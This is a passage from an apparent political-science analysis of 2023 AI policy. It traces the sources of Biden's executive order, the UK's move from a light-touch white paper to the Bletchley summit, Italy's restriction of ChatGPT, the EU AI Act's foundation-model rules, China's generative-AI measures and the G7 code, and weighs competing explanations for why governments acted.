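| Suppliers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening, with no set length |

Section 4 deals with five of the six subjects, but Biden did not adopt any of the recommendations in full. Where Alstott wanted companies to do something, the order usually made them report whether they had done it, or encouraged them to do it. His third recommendation, which he compared to the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, would have made the biggest change. It would have let the government stop a release, but Biden asked for a study instead.

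One explanation is that RAND proposed strong rules and officials weakened them. Another is that Alstott was speaking to senators, who could pass a new law, so he had reason to ask for more than a president could order under existing statutes. We cannot tell from his testimony who had an idea first. If Politico was right, he was helping with the order at around the time he testified, and may have repeated what he and the officials had already discussed. He wrote that his testimony built on earlier RAND testimony and cited Matheny's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (22 June 2023), so some of his material may date from early summer. Dated drafts from RAND and the White House would be much better evidence than either man's testimony.

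Both men had worked for Biden's science office and National Security Council before joining RAND in 2022, so they were sending proposals to offices they had recently left. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) adds that Matheny, while in the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, Matheny's former think tank. The government borrowed Buchanan from Georgetown University under a law that allows such loans, and reimbursed the university for his salary. He became one of the main designers of the restrictions on chip exports to China.

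Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump's administration had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents concern his recruitment, not the drafting of the order, but they show that people from this network were working on AI policy inside the White House in 2021 and 2022, before most politicians took an interest. These contacts may have been more useful in 2023 than anything else the network had prepared, because an adviser who already knows the officials and the limits of their powers can help them much faster than a stranger can.

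### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

If the network's concern with extinction drew attention away from present harms, as its critics claimed, we would expect the order's drafters to have had little to propose on bias or misinformation.

Both sides had reached Congress before the alarm peaked. According to the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023), Peters invited three people on 8 March: Matheny, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, an online civil rights non-profit. Biden's order later included ideas familiar to each of them.

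In April the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, called for an executive order built around the Blueprint. Conner (2023), in *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the pause letter had started a useful debate but that a pause was unlikely and would not help without a plan. "Luckily," he added, "leading experts have already provided a plan of action for AI." He meant the Blueprint, which makes this a clear example of an advocate using a new alarm to promote an older solution.

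Conner wanted every agency to apply the Blueprint to its own use of AI, and the order's minimum practices did much of this. He also asked for a White House council on AI, which Biden created, with the holder of Reed's post as chair. He proposed a national plan for job losses, and Biden ordered reports on the labour market and on help for displaced workers. Conner's list came six months before the order and resembles it more closely than Alstott's testimony does, but this does not prove that he influenced it. The Blueprint was the White House's own document, and Reed had overseen it, so he did not need a think tank to point him to it.

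Conner also proposed that the National Security Council and the science office study "potentially existential threats", such as an AI system that escaped human control. He made this proposal a month before the extinction statement, at an organisation that focused mainly on other issues. He cited the researchers and executives who had raised the alarm, so he may have been passing on their concern. He saw no conflict between this proposal and his proposals on civil rights.

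Reed took the same view. "My job is to lose sleep over both," he said of present and future harms, and he told his interviewer that the White House was as worried about scammers as about home-made biological weapons. The order's text is mostly consistent with his account. Section 4, on safety and security, takes up less than a quarter of the 36 pages, and the reporting duties for models and clusters take up about one page. Other sections cover unfair screening of tenants, discrimination in hiring, algorithms that deny people public benefits, and AI in sentencing and policing.

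Givens had spent the late summer trying to keep the White House's attention on bias as generative AI came to dominate discussion. After the order appeared, she said her organisation was "thrilled" with its measures on current problems. Her reaction counts against the claim that current problems were crowded out, since she had been watching for that. But it also suggests that the measures were not guaranteed and that groups like hers had to work for them.

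The critics have a better case on legal force than on page count. Companies had to file the reports under the Defense Production Act. On civil rights, Biden mostly told agencies to issue guidance, and he could only encourage independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But this difference may reflect the law more than anyone's priorities. A president can demand information from companies for national defence, but no equally broad statute let Biden make private firms test their hiring software for bias. The rules on rights were binding for the government's own use of AI, where he did have the authority.

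Concern about extinction was competing with many issues besides civil rights. The drafters told the Department of Homeland Security to continue revising visas for skilled workers, encouraged the telecommunications regulator to fight unwanted automated calls, and set aside up to $2 million in prizes for small-business support organisations that offered training in AI. This pattern fits Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can model, since an executive order on a popular subject attracts people who want to attach their existing problems and solutions to it.

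### How well the three accounts explain the contents

Kingdon's account fits most of the order. Four of the five provisions had predecessors in government guidance, frameworks and orders from before ChatGPT. The people who brought them together were often officials, the most important being Reed. Kingdon never limited the role of policy entrepreneur to outsiders, though the usual picture is of someone who arrives from outside with a plan.

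The reporting duty is the hard case for Kingdon's account, because nobody has produced a proposal older than ChatGPT from which officials took it. How much this matters depends on how likely a search was to find such a proposal, and the notes of private workshops and emails between advisers are not public. Suppose a search had a 40% chance of finding the proposal if officials used one, and a 10% chance of finding a similar paper that no official had read if they did not. The probability of finding nothing is then 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Someone who began with even odds should lower the probability that officials used an old proposal to 40%, which weakens Kingdon's account only slightly. The duty also combined ideas that specialists had discussed for years, so it was new mainly in its threshold, its compulsory form and its legal basis.

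Punctuated equilibrium helps to explain the form the order's ideas took more than where they came from. After the privacy bill failed, the White House was the venue with the least institutional friction, but its officials could do only what existing laws allowed. So the order requires reports instead of licences, and checks on foreign cloud customers instead of all customers. The policy image matters too, though the important change was in the image of the technology industry. Reed had turned against the industry well before 2023, and he judged AI by what he thought social media had done.

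A cascade is the weakest explanation of the order's contents. If officials had simply answered the loudest demand, we would expect the order to include a pause or at least a licensing requirement, and it had neither. Rob Atkinson, a former colleague of Reed's who ran a think tank friendly to the industry, accused the White House of "jumping on the bandwagon" in a technology panic. He may have been right about the timing, because even an official with firm views and plenty of old proposals needs other people to care before he can get several cabinet departments to meet three times a week. His criticism fits the July promises better than the order, since officials put the promises together quickly under pressure to announce something. By October they had gone back to documents that had excited almost nobody when they first appeared.

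## Why did the UK move from a light-touch white paper to the Bletchley summit?

British ministers changed the focus of their AI policy much more than the policy itself. In March 2023 they decided against a new AI law, and they kept to that decision through the Bletchley summit in November. But by June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had personally taken up the extreme risks of AI, which his ministers had covered in one sentence in March. He addressed those risks using powers that did not require a vote in Parliament.

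### One sentence in March

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March, fifteen days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. Donelan wanted Britain to become an "AI superpower". The white paper set out the government's plan for existing regulators to apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, to the uses of AI in their own fields. The government would not create a new regulator or, at first, introduce new legislation.

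Ministers announced their light-touch approach in July 2022. According to *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023), they were seeking to diverge from the European Union's AI Act.

The sentence on existential risk is in a box about a proposed central team that would monitor risks across the economy. Ministers wrote that the team would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and AI biosecurity risks. In the next paragraph they said their approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". Even so, a researcher on a programme run jointly by CSER, the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, called the sentence on existential risk encouraging.

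The white paper also bears on where the reporting duty in Biden's executive order came from, which is the hardest question about the order. Ministers thought it "premature" to make specific rules for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. But they suggested monitoring such models by the computation used to train them, which "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". They asked the public whether measuring computation would be useful.

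The white paper came out four months after ChatGPT, though officials may have drafted parts of it earlier. It suggested compulsory reporting tied to a model's size seven months before Biden ordered such reporting, but that doesn't show that Biden's drafters read it. Sunak didn't adopt the idea, even though it came from his own ministers.

### Sunak takes over

On 13 April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an article in the *Financial Times* that urged governments to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI", which he thought might destroy humanity. He had invested in companies in the race, including Anthropic, and two months after the article he was working for Sunak.

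On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later, and all three company heads signed it. One of them, Demis Hassabis, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

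Outsiders were slow to notice the government's shift. The day after the extinction statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". A week later, on 7 June, Sunak announced the summit.

| Date | What the government said about extreme risk | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March, white paper | An example of something a central team should monitor | No new law at first |
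| 24 May, joint statement | "Existential threats" were among the risks discussed | Voluntary measures and international cooperation |
| 7 June, summit announcement | Experts had compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear weapons | A summit in the autumn |
| 26 October, Sunak's speech | Humanity "could lose control of AI completely" | A testing institute, and no "rush to regulate" |

The language about risk became much stronger between March and October, but ministers never proposed a law. On 12 June, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023), by which he turned out to mean hosting the discussion. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought that month that he was moving towards greater regulation (*UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift*, 2023), which was a natural reading of the speech.

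The government already had an organisation it could use for safety research. In March, ministers had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy. According to the white paper, the taskforce was to build British capability in these models and help the country benefit from them. It received £100 million in April. On 18 June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced Hogarth as its chair and said safety research would be a key focus before the summit. The announcement cited his yearly report on the state of AI but didn't mention his article. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

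Officials modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and could make decisions without going through the usual departmental layers. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, this deliberately reduced institutional friction. The taskforce is also a good example of Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can model, since the government had the taskforce and some of the money before it settled on the problem.

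### How the summit narrowed

In June officials had promised a summit on "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". The word "including" left room for other risks.

By August Sunak had two representatives to prepare the summit: Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, and Jonathan Black, a senior official who had represented Britain in G7 negotiations. They began talks with other countries and some AI companies in early September. On 4 September the UK government said the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful AI systems created or made much worse.

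The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants published on 25 September, named two categories of risk. The first was misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to be aligned with their values and intentions.

Sunak then tried to get other governments to use his language. In October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted them to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". On 26 October, he quoted the extinction statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), but added that people need not be "losing sleep" over the risk and that some experts thought extinction would never happen.

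### What came out of Bletchley

In the declaration, the participating countries acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which gave Sunak the adjective he wanted, but they didn't use the words "existential" or "extinction". According to the UK government, they agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The countries that endorsed this included Kenya, Nigeria, India and Saudi Arabia as well as the usual Western allies.

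The roundtable discussions went further than the declaration. The chairs' summaries, published by the UK government, record that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. They also mention that "even a pause" in some development might be suitable, which had been the pause letter's main demand.

The agreement on testing changed who was supposed to examine new models. In October Sunak had complained that only the companies tested the safety of their own AI, and said they should not be "marking their own homework". According to the UK government's record, governments at Bletchley recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models. Each government would do this under its own laws. No British law required a company to hand over a model, so the tests depended on the promise of "early or priority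 access" that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had made to Sunak by June.

The AI Safety Institute would do the British tests. Sunak announced it a week before the summit. He built it from the taskforce, which had already shown the people at Bletchley the risks, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. He gave the institute a wider brief than the summit's, covering everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". It could evaluate a model but had no power to block its release.

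Sunak also proposed that a panel of experts nominated by the participants write a scientific report on AI. He modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, agreed to lead the report. France and Canada had proposed something similar for AI in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI. The idea therefore predated the alarm by several years, as Kingdon would expect.

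### The harms that were left out

Critics objected that the summit's scope excluded harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination by automated systems. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *AI Safety Summit* that organisations warning of catastrophe have the advantages of money, influence and a subject that appeals to journalists. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists.

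Some of the criticism concerned the word "frontier". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing models from regulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* dates his remark to July, when four companies had just defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which excluded every model already on the market. By the time of the summit, the British organisers had partly met Strait's objection by writing "match or exceed", which included the best current models but still excluded ordinary hiring or benefits software.

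The organisers gave their reasons in the introduction. They had two days and about 100 participants, and other international bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on misinformation, bias and the loss of jobs to automation. They wrote that the white paper covered these subjects in Britain. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, supports their point about international bodies, describing Bletchley as a complement to that wider work.

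These are reasonable grounds for keeping a short meeting narrow, but they are less convincing for British policy as a whole, because the white paper offered people harmed by AI only principles that were not legally binding. The government had no binding rules for extreme risks either, but it devoted £100 million, a new institute and much of the prime minister's attention to them.

The organisers also failed to keep the other subjects out. According to the UK government, participants suggested that harms to democracy, human rights and equality might also be urgent, and disagreed about which risks should come first. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety*, the philosopher John Tasioulas says that the declaration stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this was an admission that the original framing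 had been too narrow. Alternatively, the declaration may have become so broad because each government could refuse to sign, and adding a sentence about its concerns was an easy way to get its signature.

### Brexit, growth and a prime minister short of good news

The white paper and the summit announcement both cite Britain's departure from the European Union, but for different purposes. In March Donelan wrote that Britain was now free to choose rules that would make it an AI superpower. In June the UK government said in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that leaving allowed the country to act "more quickly and agilely". An EU member state could also have held a summit, so the June claim makes little sense as an account of Sunak's legal powers. It is better evidence that he wanted to show Britain could lead on its own.

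Sunak was also open about the economic motive. At London Tech Week he linked AI to his promise to grow the economy, and in October he said leadership in safe AI would attract "new jobs and investment". TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* described him as increasingly desperate for positive news and reported his view that a "mid-sized country" could be a trusted place from which to control AI. After the summit, Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called it "something of a coup" for him, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected the world to let Britain lead on this.

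Sunak may still have been sincere about the danger. He sought the same advantage in March and June, but the problem was new, which fits Kingdon's account of coupling rather well.

The cascade model has some support in Sunak's own explanation. He said in October that when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously". He was relying on other people's judgement, as people do in an informational cascade, but these people knew far more about the technology than he did, and he had questioned several of them in person. He also told the public that it could sleep soundly, which an official under social pressure to sound alarmed would be unlikely to do.

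Baumgartner and Jones would look for action in one venue drawing in another, and there are better signs of this in Britain than in the Senate. Sunak had discussed AI with the G7 leaders in Hiroshima in May, and he announced the summit in June, on the day he met Biden in Washington. Officials promised in the announcement that the two men would take a "coordinated approach". Each government knew what the other was doing, and they may also have competed a little. The Blavatnik School of Government mentions press reports that the United States had "upstaged" the summit.

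The change in the policy image is less clear-cut. Sunak began warning of AI's dangers but still promised growth, and in October he said the speech he really wanted to give was about AI's opportunities.

### Had the campaigners become better at campaigning?

In September 2023 Politico published an investigation of the links between Sunak's AI plans and people close to effective altruism. British groups concerned with extreme risks had access, and one of them, the think tank CLTR, gave a presentation to Downing Street. But officials there may already have made up their minds and wanted help.

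Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, remarked that his field had petitioned the government for years and was perhaps no better at it than before. He had a reason to be modest, because journalists were then asking whether people like him had too much influence. But the field had indeed petitioned for years, with very little result before 2023. If he is also right that the campaigners hadn't become more skilled, something else must explain why Sunak acted when he did.

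The idea for Sunak's institute could have come from Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who proposed in August 2021 that governments monitor the capabilities of AI systems. The institute does roughly that. The resemblance is fairly specific, because both give the task to the government itself, whereas medicine manufacturers run their own trials and a regulator checks the results. By 2023 Whittlestone was leading AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Clark's company, Anthropic, was at the May meeting. The idea could have reached Downing Street through either of them, but documents from inside the taskforce would be needed to show whether it did.

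Many of the campaigners' other proposals came later. The think tank CLTR noted in its response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), how much had happened in AI since March. A forum post, *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, lists recommendations from the safety company Conjecture, the Future of Life Institute and Clark, all written for a taskforce or summit that ministers had already announced. In these cases the government's decision prompted the proposals, the reverse of the order Kingdon describes.

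Hogarth and Clifford don't fit the model of a successful lobby very well either. Both were investors whom Sunak brought in to lead government work on AI. Hogarth had publicly argued for slowing AI companies down, but Sunak gave him a research budget.

### Freedom to act, or alarm?

A prime minister can host a summit, appoint an adviser and redirect a taskforce without Parliament's approval, which helps to explain why Downing Street acted while the US Senate was still holding hearings. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that when Sunak announced the summit, policymakers were in "a state of panic" and lawmakers were only beginning to think about a response.

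But British prime ministers had the same freedom in 2017, when Elon Musk was giving his warnings, and throughout the years when Belfield's colleagues were petitioning, so it can't explain the change in 2023. It does explain how quickly Sunak acted once he became interested. The alarm is a much more likely reason for his interest that spring, together with the chatbots that set it off and the company heads who came to see him.

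The speed is also easy to exaggerate. Sunak could announce a summit with a press release, whereas Biden's officials had to agree on 36 pages of instructions to agencies. Biden signed his order 230 days after the release of GPT-4, and Sunak opened his summit 232 days after it. Sunak still had to persuade 27 other countries, and the text they agreed to obliged them to do very little, as institutional friction would predict.

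Britain's failure to pass a law needs a separate explanation. Sunak's party had a majority in the House of Commons, so a bill on frontier AI would have met far fewer obstacles there than in Congress. Some participants wanted legislation by the end of the summit. An Oxford summary of a roundtable warned that it might already be too late to start regulating, and the Ada Lovelace Institute called for legislation, as PoliticsHome (2024) reported. Five days after the summit closed, the King's Speech set out the government's bills for the coming session, and none of them regulated frontier AI. The UK government's later response to the consultation on its white paper kept the original title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and presented the AI Safety Institute as part of the same policy. Sunak chose not to legislate for a reason his ministers had given in March, when they said they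 thought early rules would stifle innovation.

Knowing when someone in Downing Street first proposed a summit would help separate the effect of the alarm from Sunak's own plans. Officials announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement and cited the statement in the announcement. But the announcement also included prepared quotations from Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and a Microsoft executive, and officials had timed it for a visit to the White House, which is a lot to conceive and arrange in eight days. If planning began before 30 May, Sunak used the extinction statement to justify a summit he already wanted because of warnings he had heard in private.

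## Did governments outside this advocacy network act too?

Officials in Washington and London had contacts with the funders, think tanks and fellowships that had prepared for AI's extreme risks, but officials elsewhere also acted in 2023. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, had restricted ChatGPT by the end of March. The European Parliament, China's internet regulator and the G7 group of rich democracies all adopted texts on generative AI later that year. If the network was the reason governments acted, officials outside Washington and London should have done little.

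### A privacy regulator and a software bug

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI admitted that names, email addresses and parts of subscribers' card details might have leaked too. Press reports of the bug led Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, to open an inquiry, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

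Liguori and Foco (2023) list four findings by the regulator in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, did not check users' ages, and ran a service that sometimes gave false information about people. The regulator did not mention extinction or computing power.

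OpenAI's managers met the regulator by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April for the regulator to suspend its earlier order. The conditions included a notice about training data, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, although it was still working out how to correct false statements about people.

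The conditions came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016. The regulator, the Garante, had used the same method eight weeks earlier against Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot, in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). Both times it responded to press reports and limited the processing of data under Article 58 of the GDPR. All five GDPR articles that Liguori and Foco list in the ChatGPT case also appear in the Replika order. The pause letter made headlines the day before the ChatGPT order, but it can't have caused the restrictions on Replika in February.

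Italy also illustrates low institutional friction. When the regulator's board cannot meet in time, its president may act alone, but the measure lapses unless the board ratifies it within thirty days. This procedure let the regulator issue its order ten days after the bug. The regulator used its powers again in 2025 to restrict the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to the Garante (2026).

The regulator eventually fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

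### Foundation models in the European Parliament

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and imposing strict duties on others, such as software for hiring. Early versions did not mention general-purpose AI, according to National Journal's *PolicyView* (2023).

Two European Parliament committees added duties for "foundation models" to the draft EU AI Act on 11 May 2023, five days before Altman testified in the US Senate. They defined these as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Members justified the duties by citing the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June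 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

Under Article 28b of this text, developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative systems such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that the output was AI-made, guard against illegal content and provide a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

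Lawyers disagreed about how new the Parliament's text was. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) calls its approach conceptually the same as the Commission's in 2021, while the legal publisher Chambers calls the text a significant departure from earlier versions. Both descriptions are fair, since the Parliament still sorted AI systems by risk but changed the definitions and added rules for models themselves.

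The EU is an imperfect comparison, because safety groups had lobbied there before ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2021 that the AI Act should cover general-purpose systems. The Council, which represents the member states, included a section on such systems in its version of the act, and it negotiated most of that version before ChatGPT came out. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament replied publicly to the pause letter, sharing some of its concerns and promising rules tailored to foundation models.

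Policymakers in Brussels therefore heard from the network, but the Parliament's text contained few of the network's distinctive ideas. It required no licence, set no compute threshold and included no test for self-replication. Negotiators added a compute threshold of 10^25 operations to the act only in the final talks in December, less than six weeks after Biden signed his executive order.

### Chinese content rules and a G7 code

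China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, by coincidence the day Italy set its conditions. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies in July, and they took effect on 15 August. Companies offering generative AI to the public had to uphold "core socialist values", use lawful training data, protect personal information and label AI-made images and video. If a service could influence public opinion, the company had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

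Chinese officials had most of their chatbot regulation ready before ChatGPT's release. They had required companies to register recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and they issued rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) on 25 November 2022, five days before the release. In practice, companies needed official approval before launching a chatbot to the public, so China came closer to licensing than the United States or Britain did. The approval requirement was mainly meant to control what chatbots told people.

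G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, both of which built on principles the OECD had adopted in 2019. The code asks companies to test their models, protect model weights and develop watermarks, much as the White House promises had in July. It also lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves among the risks to assess. The United States and Britain belong to the G7, and Biden signed his order on the same day, so the code is better evidence that the network's ideas spread than that governments acted independently of them.

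| | Main older source | Link to the network | Compute threshold or self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | GDPR, 2016 | None known | Neither |
| European Parliament | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Lobbying since 2021, pause letter | Neither |
| China | Rules on algorithms and synthetic media, 2022 | None known | Neither |
| G7 | OECD principles, 2019 | Through American and British officials | Self-replication |

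### What four cases can establish

Italy is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim that governments needed the network to act at all. Attention was nearly enough there because the regulator already had the power to enforce a law that applied to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also an existing product that the regulator could act on. Elon Musk's warnings in 2017 had attracted attention too, but they were about machines that did not exist.

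Each body asked for the kinds of measures it already used. Privacy officials asked for privacy notices, and internet censors asked for control over content. On this evidence, the network mostly affected which dangers governments addressed and which instruments they used. Without it, Biden might well have issued an order on discrimination, privacy and cybersecurity, but he would have been less likely to ask companies for test results on self-replication. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. Such talk played no part in the Italian case.

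The comparison can't measure how large the network's effect was, because Washington and London differed from Rome and Beijing in many ways besides the presence of safety advocates. The difference that most complicates the comparison is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are American or British. Officials might have heard about extreme risks from these companies even if no foundation had funded a fellowship. To separate the two influences, we would need a country with leading laboratories and no advocates, or the reverse, and none of the four cases fits either description very well.

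The four cases are also not independent of one another, so they provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out that societies may share a custom because one copied it from another. A week after the Italian order, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance called it "a wake-up call" that would start a dialogue in Europe, according to the firm's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023). Europe's privacy regulators set up a joint taskforce on ChatGPT the following week. The Parliament also changed its definition of an AI system to match the OECD's, as the lawyers' network GALA (2023) notes, and the G7 relied on the OECD as well.

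The four cases are also all ones in which governments acted. Indians had the same chatbot and the same headlines, but their government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI. Attention was therefore not enough to produce action everywhere, and a fair estimate of how often it was enough would have to include the many governments that did nothing.

### Company interest

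Large technology companies may have used the excitement over ChatGPT to get the policies they wanted, which could explain government action in 2023 without a safety network or a cascade. The extreme form of this is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's.

In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) make their argument in Kingdon's terms, treating the launch of ChatGPT and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest companies. They use the term more loosely than Birkland does, though *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, also argues that product launches should count as focusing events.

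In a poster on the same research, Khanal and colleagues describe how the companies influence each of Kingdon's streams:

- In the problem stream, they hire leading researchers, pay for academic work and fund journalism, which makes criticism of them less prominent.
- In the policy stream, they own the digital infrastructure, so solutions that use their products look cheaper and more feasible.
- In the politics stream, they lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with governments.

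Khanal and colleagues conclude that the streams are no longer independent. This strengthens the older objection to Kingdon that problems and solutions often come from the same people. It also makes their account hard to refute, because a company active in every stream can seem responsible for almost any outcome. Their later paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), proposes a new category for actors who work across all streams and stages of policy.

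The company explanation should at least predict rules that companies want, but it does this poorly in Europe. Meta (2023) asked for the Parliament's copyright provisions to be removed from Article 28b, arguing that an existing directive already covered the subject. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* proposed a narrower definition of a foundation model that would exclude, for example, weather-modelling programs. Both companies were trying to weaken rules that politicians had already written. Italy's regulator forced OpenAI to change its service within a month.

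Company interest better explains what happened in Washington, where officials negotiated the July promises with the companies that would have to keep them. But by December, Meta and IBM had formed an alliance to promote open models, which anyone can download and change, while Google, Microsoft and OpenAI favoured closed ones, according to National Journal. A rule that helped one group could hurt the other, so a researcher can predict little from company interest without specifying which company.

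Licensing is the proposal critics most often call self-serving. Deborah Raji objected that only a few rich companies could comply, so licences would protect them from competitors. Brent Skorup of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, had a similar worry about Biden's order. He told GZERO Media (2023) that "many modest-sized and open-source companies" would face unexpected scrutiny. Open Philanthropy replied to critics like Raji that rules for frontier models would burden only the richest companies.

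A rough calculation supports Open Philanthropy's position if the rule applies above 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting requirement. An H100 chip running at 40% of 10^15 operations per second would take about 69 million hours to reach that threshold. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the computation alone would cost about $140 million, which few modest-sized companies could have paid in 2023. But if the price of computation halved every two years, the same run would cost about $17 million after six years, and the rule would cover far more developers unless officials raised the threshold.

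Raji's objection is stronger against the licensing plan in the Senate. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted it to cover high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which a company can develop with very little computation. Even among frontier developers, the cost of a licence would burden a newcomer more than Google. Whether licensing protects large companies therefore depends on which systems need a licence and how much compliance costs, and the Senate never settled either question.

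### Rivalry between states

Governments may also have acted because they wanted to lead the world in AI or in the rules for it. These two ambitions favor opposite policies, so researchers can use rivalry to explain any outcome if they choose between them afterwards.

Governments have reason to legislate early if they want to lead on rules, but to hold back if they want to lead in the technology. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for international companies applying EU standards across their business because that is simpler than keeping several sets. The prospect of repeating the GDPR's influence played an important part in debates on the AI Act. In the United States, Schumer suggested that a law like the EU's could put American firms at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, according to National Journal. Araz Taeihagh,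 who co-wrote the study on technology companies, told NUS, his university in Singapore, that competition between the United States and China makes both less willing to regulate their own firms.

Competition between governments to set AI rules fits the events of autumn 2023 quite well. Biden signed his executive order two days before Sunak's summit, and GZERO Media wrote that this took some attention away from Sunak. But Sunak had announced the summit in June and the White House had promised the order in July, so competition could more easily have affected the exact dates than the decisions to act.

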